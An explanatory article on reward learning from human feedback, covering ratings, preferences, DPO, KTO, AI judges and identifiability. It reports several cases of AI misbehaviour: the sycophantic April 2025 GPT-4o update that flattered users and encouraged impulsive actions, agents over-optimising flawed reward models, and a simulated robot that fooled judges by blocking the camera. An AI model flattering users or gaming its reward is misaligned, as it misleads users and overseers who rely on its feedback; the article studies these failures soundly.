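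TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that built on earlier lessons. It also forgot some of what it had learned, and MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case that shows why. They taught the robot to stay still near a ball with many rapid presses, and then to drive towards a cylinder. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it with a single press, and it drove off. Suppose TAMER predicted feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A reward of 1 is less than predicted, so it lowers the estimate for staying, possibly below 3. In COACH, any positive press makes the action more likely.

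This comparison favours COACH somewhat, since the trainer was one of its inventors and used teaching strategies that it was designed to support. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH with an eligibility trace converges when the feedback equals the advantage. But a trainer can't see the agent's policy, so she can only estimate the advantage by watching the agent.

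### Rating whole attempts

A person can watch a clip and rate it "bad", "neutral" or "good" instead of reacting to single actions. Summing rewards is safer here because the rating covers the whole clip. For example, a robot that paces back and forth in front of the door can get a "bad" even if half of its steps were in the right direction. The learner fits a reward model whose total over each clip agrees with the ratings.

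An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, divides the possible totals into bands, one for each rating, and pulls every clip towards the middle of its band. This treats all "good" clips as nearly equal, and someone has to choose the boundaries. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use only the order of the ratings. Their method, R4, picks one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted total reward, and computes

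loss = average of (predicted rank − rating)²

If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in whole-number jumps, which don't show which way to adjust the model, so R4 uses a smoothed version. If the ratings are consistent and the model can represent the rater's true reward, R4's best solutions are exactly the reward functions that put the rating classes in the right order.

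Eight people rated clips of a simulated robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. Kharyal and colleagues trained reward models on 100 of each person's ratings per task. Agents trained with R4 averaged −27.7 at reaching and 1,410 at hopping, compared with −44.6 and 724 for the earlier method (higher is better). The R4 agents did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings computed from the true reward.

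With a program as the rater, R4 achieved higher final scores than the earlier method and three preference-based methods in four of six other simulated tasks. Each method got the same number of labels, although a comparison requires watching two clips and a rating only one. Because the program never misjudges a clip, these results can't show whether people are more accurate at scoring or at comparing.

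### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Chatbot users can evaluate an answer with one click, usually without seeing an alternative. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a language model on such unpaired labels. For each answer, it computes

log (probability under the model / probability under a frozen earlier copy)

and compares this with the average for the model's own answers. Training pushes good answers above the average and bad ones below it, and the push fades once an answer is far enough on the right side. Developers can also give the two labels different weights, which helps when one is much rarer than the other. KTO can learn from a fixed set of labelled answers, so the model doesn't have to generate new ones for people to judge.

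Labels from users are cheap and plentiful, but they may not measure what the developer wants. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

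OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

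The problem also got through testing. OpenAI's automated evaluations gave good results but did not measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

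The trial could not have been an independent check on the new reward signal, because both relied on whether users liked the answers. A click records a user's reaction at that moment, and a user who is told that her impulsive plan is brilliant may not find out for weeks that it isn't. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but collecting more of their clicks would have measured their immediate approval more precisely, not the quality of the advice.

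### What evaluations require

People can evaluate only what the agent does. If it never gets near the goal, nobody can tell it that the last few steps are good. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) addressed this by first giving a TAMER agent one demonstration, which reduced the feedback it needed to learn a maze. One author did all the training. At least three quarters of the feedback to agents without a demonstration was negative, so not every trainer gives more positive feedback than negative.

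The behaviour must also be easy to follow. Tetris pieces fell slowly enough for trainers to judge each placement, but trainers can't judge each action separately when an agent takes several a second. Clips can also be too short. Kharyal and colleagues used up to 200 steps for the hopping robot because 50 weren't enough to assess it. TAMER and COACH can learn on a real robot while the trainer watches, without using a simulator or returning to earlier states. Rating-based methods need fewer judgments, but the agent then needs many more practice runs against the reward model.

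The teacher doesn't have to be able to perform the task. In Knox and Stone's car experiment, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15. But a teacher who judges single actions has to foresee their consequences, and Knox and Stone say that TAMER might need changes to handle hidden behaviour and delayed results.

A rating should mean the same thing each time. Kharyal and colleagues let people choose their own scales, which ranged from 4 to 12 classes. This caused no conflict because each reward model learned from one person, but pooling the raw numbers would have mixed incompatible scales. One person's standards can also shift as the agent improves. When R4 collects ratings during training, it therefore starts with several classes for poor attempts and later merges them into a single "low quality" class. Because R4 learns the average rating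 for each clip, it can tolerate random inconsistency, but not a bias that gives worse clips higher ratings on average.

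## What can be learned from preferences?

Preferences avoid inconsistent rating scales, but a choice between two attempts doesn't show how much better one is than the other. The learner has to infer that from how often people choose one kind of behaviour over another, which requires a model of how people choose.

### From choices to rewards

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two attempts have total rewards R₁ and R₂, a person prefers the first with probability

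P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

For example, if pushing a peg halfway in has a reward of 2 and hovering above the hole has a reward of 1, people prefer the half-inserted peg 73% of the time. If full insertion has a reward of 5, they prefer it to hovering 98% of the time. Adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with a reward difference of 1 equivalent to about 174 Elo points.

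The learner starts with the choices and looks for rewards that would explain them. A neural network, the reward model, predicts a reward for each step, and the learner adds these up over each attempt to get R₁ and R₂. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ log P(the choice the person made)

If the model scores one attempt 1 point higher than another, the loss is 0.31 when the person agrees and 1.31 when she disagrees. If the gap is 10 points, a disagreement adds 10 to the loss, so one mistaken answer can outweigh many careful ones. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which means no answer can add more than 3 to the loss.

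### The loop

Christiano and colleagues' method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent runs its policy, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. A program selects pairs of clips from these runs, each one to two seconds long, and a person picks the better clip. She can also call them equally good or decline to compare them.
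3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

The agent never has to return to a particular state, so the two clips in a pair usually start from different situations. To choose useful pairs, the program trains three reward models and selects the pairs for which their predictions differ most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that had a ground-truth reward, which they hid from the agent. In the standard versions of some of the robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn that falling matters. They also removed these endings so that the agent could learn about the task only from the comparisons.

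On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more reward did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success.

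Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, people favoured any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's score with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the robot tasks, so small differences mean little.

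The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took them less than an hour. They did not have to demonstrate a backflip with the robot's body or write a formula for one.

People compared less than 1% of what the agents did, yet in 2017 their judgments already cost about as much as the computation. The researchers estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

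### Why the comparisons have to continue

In another version of the experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agents sometimes behaved bizarrely as a result. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early comparisons, and the agent maximised that part.

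This is over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps raising the predicted reward after the real quality of its behaviour has stopped improving. It happens because the agent tries far more behaviour than people label. For example, a trick that the reward model overrates might turn up once in 100,000 clips. A set of 5,500 comparisons contains 11,000 clips, so there is about a 90% chance that no judge sees the trick. But an agent that practises for millions of steps is likely to find it, and will then use it more and more. If people keep comparing clips from the current policy, they soon see the trick and reject it, and the reward model learns from their answers.

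Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Developers commonly penalise the policy for drifting too far from an earlier version, or stop early, as DeepSeek did with its preference-based rewards for R1.

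### Learning directly from fixed pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed for language models in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the original model. With that penalty, the best policy for a reward r has a known formula:

π(y) = π_copy(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

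Here π(y) is the probability of writing answer y, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_copy(y)) + β log Z

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so they share Z. It cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards. The predicted preference then depends only on probabilities that the two models can compute, and the developer can minimise the usual loss by adjusting the policy directly.

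At the start, the policy and the copy are identical, so the predicted preference is 50%. With β = 0.1, raising it to 90% requires the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one, to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, small changes per token can produce this factor. If both answers are 100 tokens long, each token's probability only has to rise in the preferred answer and fall in the rejected one by 10–12%.

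The loss depends only on this ratio, so training can make both answers less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody has compared. DPO also assumes that the policy alone determines the answer, as it does for a chatbot. In most robot tasks, chance events in the environment also affect the trajectory, so the formula does not hold exactly.

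| Method | When people compare | Environment access |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | Before training | None |
| Reward model from fixed pairs, then reinforcement learning | Before training | Many runs |
| Christiano and colleagues' loop | Throughout training | Many runs, some of which people watch |

DPO still needs pairs of attempts, but these can come from another model or from old recordings. A developer can also alternate between training with DPO and collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers, which again requires runs of the policy and judges during training.

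### Is comparing better than scoring?

Scores seem to contain everything that comparisons do and more, because items can be ranked by their scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this reasoning in seven experiments with online workers. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and checked how often each group got the order wrong. For taglines and search results, which had no correct answer, they measured how often people disagreed.

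| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
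| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

In every task, people were faster and more accurate at comparing two things than at scoring each one. When people estimated distances between cities, the order implied by their numbers was barely better than chance, while people asked to compare the distances got 83% right. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one, so the argument that scores contain all the information in comparisons fails for human judges.

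But this test ignores the extra detail in a score, so the researchers also estimated the actual quantities in three of the tasks. They used all the information from five randomly chosen people per method and repeated this 100 times. They rescaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1. The average squared error for distances was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores, and for pitch it was 0.444 and 0.508. For spelling mistakes it was 0.358 and 0.350, effectively a tie given how much the results varied between draws. Comparisons still gave the more accurate ranking in all three tasks.

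The theory helps explain when scoring should win. Shah and colleagues treat a score as the true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ_score. A comparison shows only whether the difference between two qualities, plus noise with standard deviation σ_comp, is positive or negative. With n judgments spread evenly over d items, the best possible average squared error from scores is

d × σ_score² / n

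and from comparisons it is at most

(5/κ²) × d × σ_comp² / n

where κ depends on how large the differences in quality are compared with the noise, and is never more than 1/4. Both errors shrink in proportion to d/n, so a bigger budget doesn't change which method is better. What matters is the noise. If people can score about as consistently as they compare, scoring wins because each score contains more information.

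Since 5/κ² is at least 80, the theorem guarantees better results from comparisons only when scores are at least nine times as noisy. The pitch experiment suggests that a much smaller difference can be enough. Because the theorem doesn't give the exact threshold, Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing.

Which pairs people compare also matters. The researchers' bound on the error grows with the square of the number of items when comparisons cover all pairs evenly, but with the cube when the items form two groups linked by only one compared pair. In that case, the judges' answers may be enough to rank the items within each group well but give little evidence about how the two groups compare.

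Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons have another advantage over scores, even without human error. When a program supplied perfect scores or perfect comparisons of robot clips, the agents learned much better from comparisons. The rewards varied widely in size, which made the scores hard for a neural network to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better.

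### Turning a preference problem into a reward problem

Comparing may be easier for people, but it could still make the agent's job harder, since a preference reveals less than a reward. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that an agent can often learn from preferences with the same amount of practice. Their method places an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the human judges:

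1. The agent acts at random once and keeps the resulting trajectory as a reference.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new trajectory, the interface considers all the reward functions that still fit the judges' earlier answers. If they roughly agree on how much better the new trajectory is than the reference, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, judges compare the new trajectory with the reference many times. The interface converts the percentage who prefer it into a reward difference and discards the reward functions that don't fit.

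For example, if judges prefer the new trajectory 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a difference of 1. The algorithm needs no more runs than it would with a true reward, provided it can tolerate small errors. The number of questions to people is at most on the order of

D² / (α²g²)

ignoring logarithmic factors. D measures how complex the possible reward functions are, g is the reward error that the algorithm tolerates, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that relates reward differences to preference probabilities. The amount of practice doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent could practise for ten times as long without asking ten times as many questions.

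This guarantee can require a very large number of comparisons because of the slope. For the Bradley–Terry curve, 1/α² is about 26 if total rewards differ by at most 1, but about 490 million if they can differ by 10. At a difference of 10, judges nearly always prefer the better trajectory, so their answers are almost the same as at a difference of 9. A skilled agent's trajectories would often be this much better than a random reference.

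The proof also treats repeated answers as independent. A person who sees the same pair twice will probably answer the same way, so in practice the interface would need many judges. The percentage would then measure disagreement between judges as well as the size of the difference.

Wang and colleagues also proved that two of their assumptions are necessary. One is that judges sometimes make mistakes. If the better trajectory always wins, it can be impossible to identify the best policy. For example, a robot might have to choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that leads to the best or the worst result with equal probability. Perfect judges reveal the order of the three results, but not whether the mediocre one is closer to the best or to the worst, which determines whether the risk is worth taking. Occasional mistakes help reveal this, because people confuse similar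 results more often than very different ones.

The second result is that the best policy can again be impossible to determine if the learner doesn't know the curve that translates reward differences into percentages, even if there are only two possible curves. So even with unlimited comparisons, a learner can recover the size of a difference only by assuming something about how people make mistakes.

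Sometimes no reward function fits people's preferences. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance because they notice a different feature in each pair. For such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy would choose each of the three equally often if the preferences were equally strong. They show that an agent can find such a policy by treating the problem as a game between two learners.

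### What judges can't see or tell

A comparison teaches the agent only about differences that the judge notices. The standard reward for the simulated robots penalizes too much force in the joints, but human judges can't see this force in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. An engineer who needed a robot with low joint forces would have to display the forces on the screen, or measure them and add a penalty to the reward.

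The two attempts also have to be comparable. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people answer unreliably when two options are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. Its method therefore selects pairs a moderate distance apart that split the remaining possibilities evenly. The assumption is plausible, but it conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model, in which people become more reliable as the difference in reward grows.

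Clip length involves a similar compromise. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time just to understand a short clip. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers used the shortest clips that people could understand quickly.

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. Ranking 1,000 attempts therefore takes at least 8,530 error-free choices on average if every order is equally likely at first. If the judge is right only 90% of the time, each choice carries about half a bit, and a choice the learner can already predict carries almost no information. A perfectly reliable score from 1 to 100 could carry up to 6.6 bits, but people's scores are rarely that precise.

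Judges can also be fooled. In a 2017 blog post about learning from human preferences, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to hold the object. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake, because the judges were consistently wrong. OpenAI added lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

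### AI models as judges

A language model can also compare the options, which removes most of the cost of human judgment. This works well only if the model can recognise the better option. Judging overall quality can be much harder than checking an answer against a rubric's specific criteria, particularly when no one can verify the answer.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Afterwards, they agreed on 68% of the comparisons in which they had strong confidence. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues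 estimated that another researcher would agree about which proposal is better in 77% of these pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the preferences. Each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and nearly all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. A single model that guessed would do as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have paid too much attention to how closely each one followed the question.

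The people and the models also judged under different conditions. The models saw both proposals together, but the 77% estimate for people uses a randomly chosen researcher's score for each proposal, so different people may have scored the two. When the same researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but this covered only 50 of the pairs.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and couldn't search the web.

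Judges that are each right 60% of the time could still be useful if their errors were independent, because the majority verdict of 101 of them would be right about 98% of the time. But 101 copies of the same model are likely to share many errors, and an agent trained on their verdicts can learn to exploit those errors.

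## How much does each signal reveal about the reward?

Several reward functions can fit the same answers, so even a judge who never made a mistake could leave the reward uncertain. More answers remove some of this uncertainty, but not always all of it. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of one kind would determine the reward. To compare the signals on this measure, we need to describe them all in the same way.

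### Every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide one by treating every signal as a choice. The person picks an option c from a set of options, and a "grounding function" ψ translates each option into a trajectory. The more reward that trajectory earns, the more likely she is to pick the option:

P(c) = e^(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β × r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in the set

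Here r is the total reward of a trajectory, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always picks it. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If an option can lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

| Signal | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
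| Comparison | The two attempts on the screen | That attempt |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | That trajectory |
| Correction by pushing the robot | Every push she could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Correction by supplying a better attempt | The robot's attempt and the better one | That attempt |
| Stop | Pressing the button or doing nothing | Standing still from that moment on, or finishing the planned path |
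| Good/bad label | "Good" or "bad" | "Good" stands for what the robot did, "bad" for what she expected it to do |

The description also covers less obvious signals. A reward function that a designer writes by hand is a choice among those she might have written, and it represents the behaviour it produces in the environments where she tried it. The learner can then treat it as evidence of what she wants, while allowing that it may be wrong in other environments. An instruction is also a choice among possible instructions. A robot could obey "do not go into the water" by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have given a different instruction.

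Numerical scores fit this scheme less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes them by mapping every possible score for an attempt to the attempt itself. The formula alone would then make all scores equally likely, so the learner also needs an assumption about how the score relates to the reward.

The person sees all her options only in a comparison. For a demonstration, the learner has to assume what else she could have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can worsen the estimate of the reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such mistakes and finds that some kinds make no difference on average.

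### A worked example

Suppose a robot picks fruit, and its reward depends on the weight of apples and pears it brings back:

reward = w·f = w₁ × (kg of apples) + w₂ × (kg of pears)

The true value of a kilogram is the same for both fruits, so w = (1, 1), but the learner doesn't know this. The robot can make three attempts:

- A brings back 2 kg of apples, worth 2.
- B brings back 1 kg of apples and 2 kg of pears, worth 3.
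- C brings back 2.5 kg of pears, worth 2.5.

We can picture w as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with apples along the horizontal axis and pears along the vertical. Doubling its length doubles every reward and leaves the ranking of the attempts unchanged, so only its direction matters. At first the arrow could point anywhere in the full 360 degrees, since the teacher might dislike either fruit. If she never makes a mistake, each signal narrows the possible directions as follows.

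| What the teacher does | What the learner can conclude | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers B to A | 2w₂ ≥ w₁ | 180° |
| Takes over from A and produces B | 2w₂ ≥ w₁ | 180° |
| Demonstrates B | 2w₂ ≥ w₁ and 2w₁ ≥ w₂ | About 37° |
| Prefers B to A, B to C, and C to A | The same, and 2.5w₂ ≥ 2w₁ | About 25° |
| Scores A at 2 and B at 3 | w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 | None |

Switching from A to B gives up one kilogram of apples for two of pears, so preferring B means that two kilograms of pears are worth at least one of apples. This rules out half of the arrow's possible directions. A demonstration of B also shows that B is at least as good as C, so the arrow must point between 27 and 63 degrees above the apple axis. Preferring C to A raises the lower limit to 39 degrees. Exact scores give two equations with two unknowns, so they determine the arrow's length as well as its direction.

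The takeover reveals no more than the first comparison if the teacher's only options are to let the robot finish A or to produce B. If the learner assumes the teacher chose B from everything she could have done, the takeover becomes a demonstration and leaves 37 degrees. A "good" label for B means that B beats whatever the teacher expected. If she expected A, the label is equivalent to the first comparison, but the learner can't see what she expected.

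Not intervening can also count as a choice. If the teacher watches the robot pick its first kilogram of apples in attempt A and lets it continue, she presumably thinks a second kilogram is worth having, so w₁ ≥ 0. Together with a preference for B over A, this constraint leaves 63 degrees.

The example also shows how a wrong assumption about the teacher's options can mislead the learner. Suppose the teacher couldn't have produced C because the pear tree was out of her reach. If w is (1, 1), assuming she could have is harmless, because B is better than C. But if w is (1, 3), C is worth 7.5 and B only 7. She demonstrates B because it is the best she can do, and a learner that assumes C was available wrongly rules out the true reward.

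So far the teacher has been perfect. With β = 1, she would demonstrate B only about 51% of the time, C 31% and A 19%. The learner can then no longer rule out any direction completely, but it can still update its beliefs. A teacher who valued only apples, with w = (1, 0), would demonstrate B about 24% of the time, so one demonstration of B roughly doubles the odds that the teacher values both equally rather than only apples. If each signal depends only on the reward, the learner can combine several signals, even of different kinds, by multiplying their probabilities.

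### Five queries or unlimited queries

In the fruit example, one demonstration revealed as much as two comparisons, but the third comparison revealed something the demonstration couldn't. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, find the same pattern more generally. They assume the teacher never errs and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the fruit example.

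Their first test used a small grid with two kinds of cell, each with its own weight. They drew random sets of one to 20 queries for each type of feedback and measured the share of possible weights that still fitted the answers. For every number of queries they tried, demonstrations left the smallest share, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

Demonstrations did well because each one contains many choices. If an expert takes ten steps with four possible actions at each, her demonstration implies 30 inequalities, because each action she chose was at least as good as the three alternatives. Many of these may overlap, but a comparison gives only one. A single demonstration narrowed the possible weights to a thin wedge. Comparisons took 15 to 20 queries to get close to this, and corrections and stops levelled off with a much wider range of weights still possible. Counting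 queries favours demonstrations, however, because producing a whole trajectory usually takes more work than choosing between two.

With unlimited data, comparisons reveal the most about the reward, followed in the example grid by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave less ambiguity than each of the other three. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, so an unlimited number of them ranks every trajectory. A demonstration shows only that the best trajectory beats the others from the same starting point. It doesn't rank two inferior trajectories, such as A and C in the fruit example. In their model, a correction compares two trajectories with the same start, and a stop compares a trajectory with a halted version of itself, so a stop gives information only about the features on that path.

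The proof requires at least one ranking that the other signal doesn't already imply, which excludes very simple environments. Comparisons never overtook demonstrations within the test's 20 queries, so the test doesn't show how many comparisons a teacher would need in practice. Jeon and colleagues found a similar progression when a program chose the most informative type of question at each point. Demonstrations were best at first, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later.

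Which queries the teacher answers can matter more than their type. In a second set of tests, a robot had to cross rooms containing lava. When a program picked queries at random, the robot learned more from stops than from comparisons. People would stop the robot just before it entered the lava, and avoiding lava was by far the most important thing to learn. Comparisons revealed less about this because two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

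### What unlimited data leaves open

Larian and colleagues assume that a few known features determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and lets every transition between states have its own reward. This allows many more possible reward functions, some of which fit the data no matter how much is collected.

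Potential shaping is one source of ambiguity. It adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′. Since the bonus doesn't change the best policy, nobody can tell from that policy whether the reward includes it.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for pushing a peg into a hole and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 1 when the peg is above the hole and 0 otherwise. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′ gives a new reward of 0.9 for arriving above the hole, −0.1 for each step spent hovering there, −1 for moving away and 0 for inserting the peg. A robot that arrives above the hole in its first step and inserts the peg in its second gets a return of 0.9 under both rewards. If it hovers there forever instead, it gets 0 under both, even though the two rewards seem to describe different tasks.

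In general, shaping changes the return of a complete attempt by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If all attempts start with the same potential, every return shifts by the same amount, so the shaping can't be detected by comparing complete attempts, only by comparing shorter clips. Under the original reward, a clip of the insertion is better than a clip of the peg arriving above the hole, but under the shaped reward it is worse. This assumes people judge a clip only by the reward earned during it and ignore how promising the final position looks.

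The table lists what Skalse and colleagues prove for unlimited data from a single environment. "Noisy" means the person errs exactly as the choice formula predicts, with a known β. No source reveals the reward for transitions that can't happen.

| What the learner observes | What remains undetermined | Enough to find the best policy there? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy of a perfect expert | Everything except which actions are best in each state | Yes |
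| The policy of a noisy expert | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes | Yes |
| Exact scores of complete attempts | Shaping that is zero at every start | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete attempts | Shaping that is equal at every start | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing | Yes |
| Perfect comparisons of clips of any length | The scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |
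| Perfect choices between gambles on complete attempts | The scale, and shaping that is equal at every start | Yes |

A perfect expert's policy leaves more ambiguity about the reward than almost any other source. This result assumes that she takes each of the actions tied for best some of the time. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any demonstration, because every action would be equally good. If the learner sees only her trajectories, it also learns very little about rewards in states she never visits.

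### Why mistakes can be informative

The table reflects Wang, Liu and Jin's point that a judge's occasional mistakes can be informative. In the fruit example, a noisy judge with β = 1 prefers B to A 73% of the time and B to C 62% of the time. To turn such a percentage p into a difference in reward, the learner computes

difference = (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p))

This gives differences of 1 and 0.5, and therefore two equations:

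2w₂ − w₁ = 1
w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 0.5

The only solution is w = (1, 1). Two noisy comparisons, repeated often enough, determine the reward exactly, while all three perfect comparisons left a 25-degree range of possible directions. Skalse and colleagues use the same formula to recover the reward of any single step. The judge compares a clip of that step with an empty clip, whose reward is zero. If she prefers the step 88% of the time and β is 1, the step's reward is 2.

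A noisy expert reveals more about the reward than a perfect one when her mistakes depend on the reward. If she makes one mistake often and another rarely, the more frequent one must lose less reward. Random mistakes, such as an occasional jerk of the hand, don't provide this information.

As before, the learner has to know the exact form of the noise and needs many independent answers about each pair. If only β is unknown, the learner can still recover the direction of w but not its length. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets for language models usually contain only one comparison of any two answers. The percentage of people who prefer an answer can also measure how obvious a difference is instead of how much it matters. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice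 to dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important.

### When chance affects the outcome

Perfect comparisons show only the order of the outcomes, which may not be enough when the robot has to decide whether to take a risk. In the fruit example, suppose that it can no longer choose B directly. One path leads to C. The other leads to B with a probability of 60% and to A otherwise, so its average value is

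0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6

This is slightly more than C's 2.5, so the robot should take the risky path. But weights of (1, 1.5) also put B first, C second and A last. Under those weights, C is worth 3.75 and the risky path only 3.2, so the robot should choose C. No number of perfect comparisons between the three attempts can settle which path is better.

A similar problem arises with language models even if each answer is entirely predictable. Training that improves some answers often makes others worse, and Whitfill and Slocum found that 27% of the prompts they tracked during one DPO run had a higher loss than at the start. Developers therefore have to weigh one prompt against another. In one of their examples, the first model corrects a critical medical error, worth 100 points, while the second is slightly better on two other prompts, worth 0.2 points each, and so wins two of the three comparisons.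 Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only rankings of the answers can always pick the best model when such trade-offs arise.

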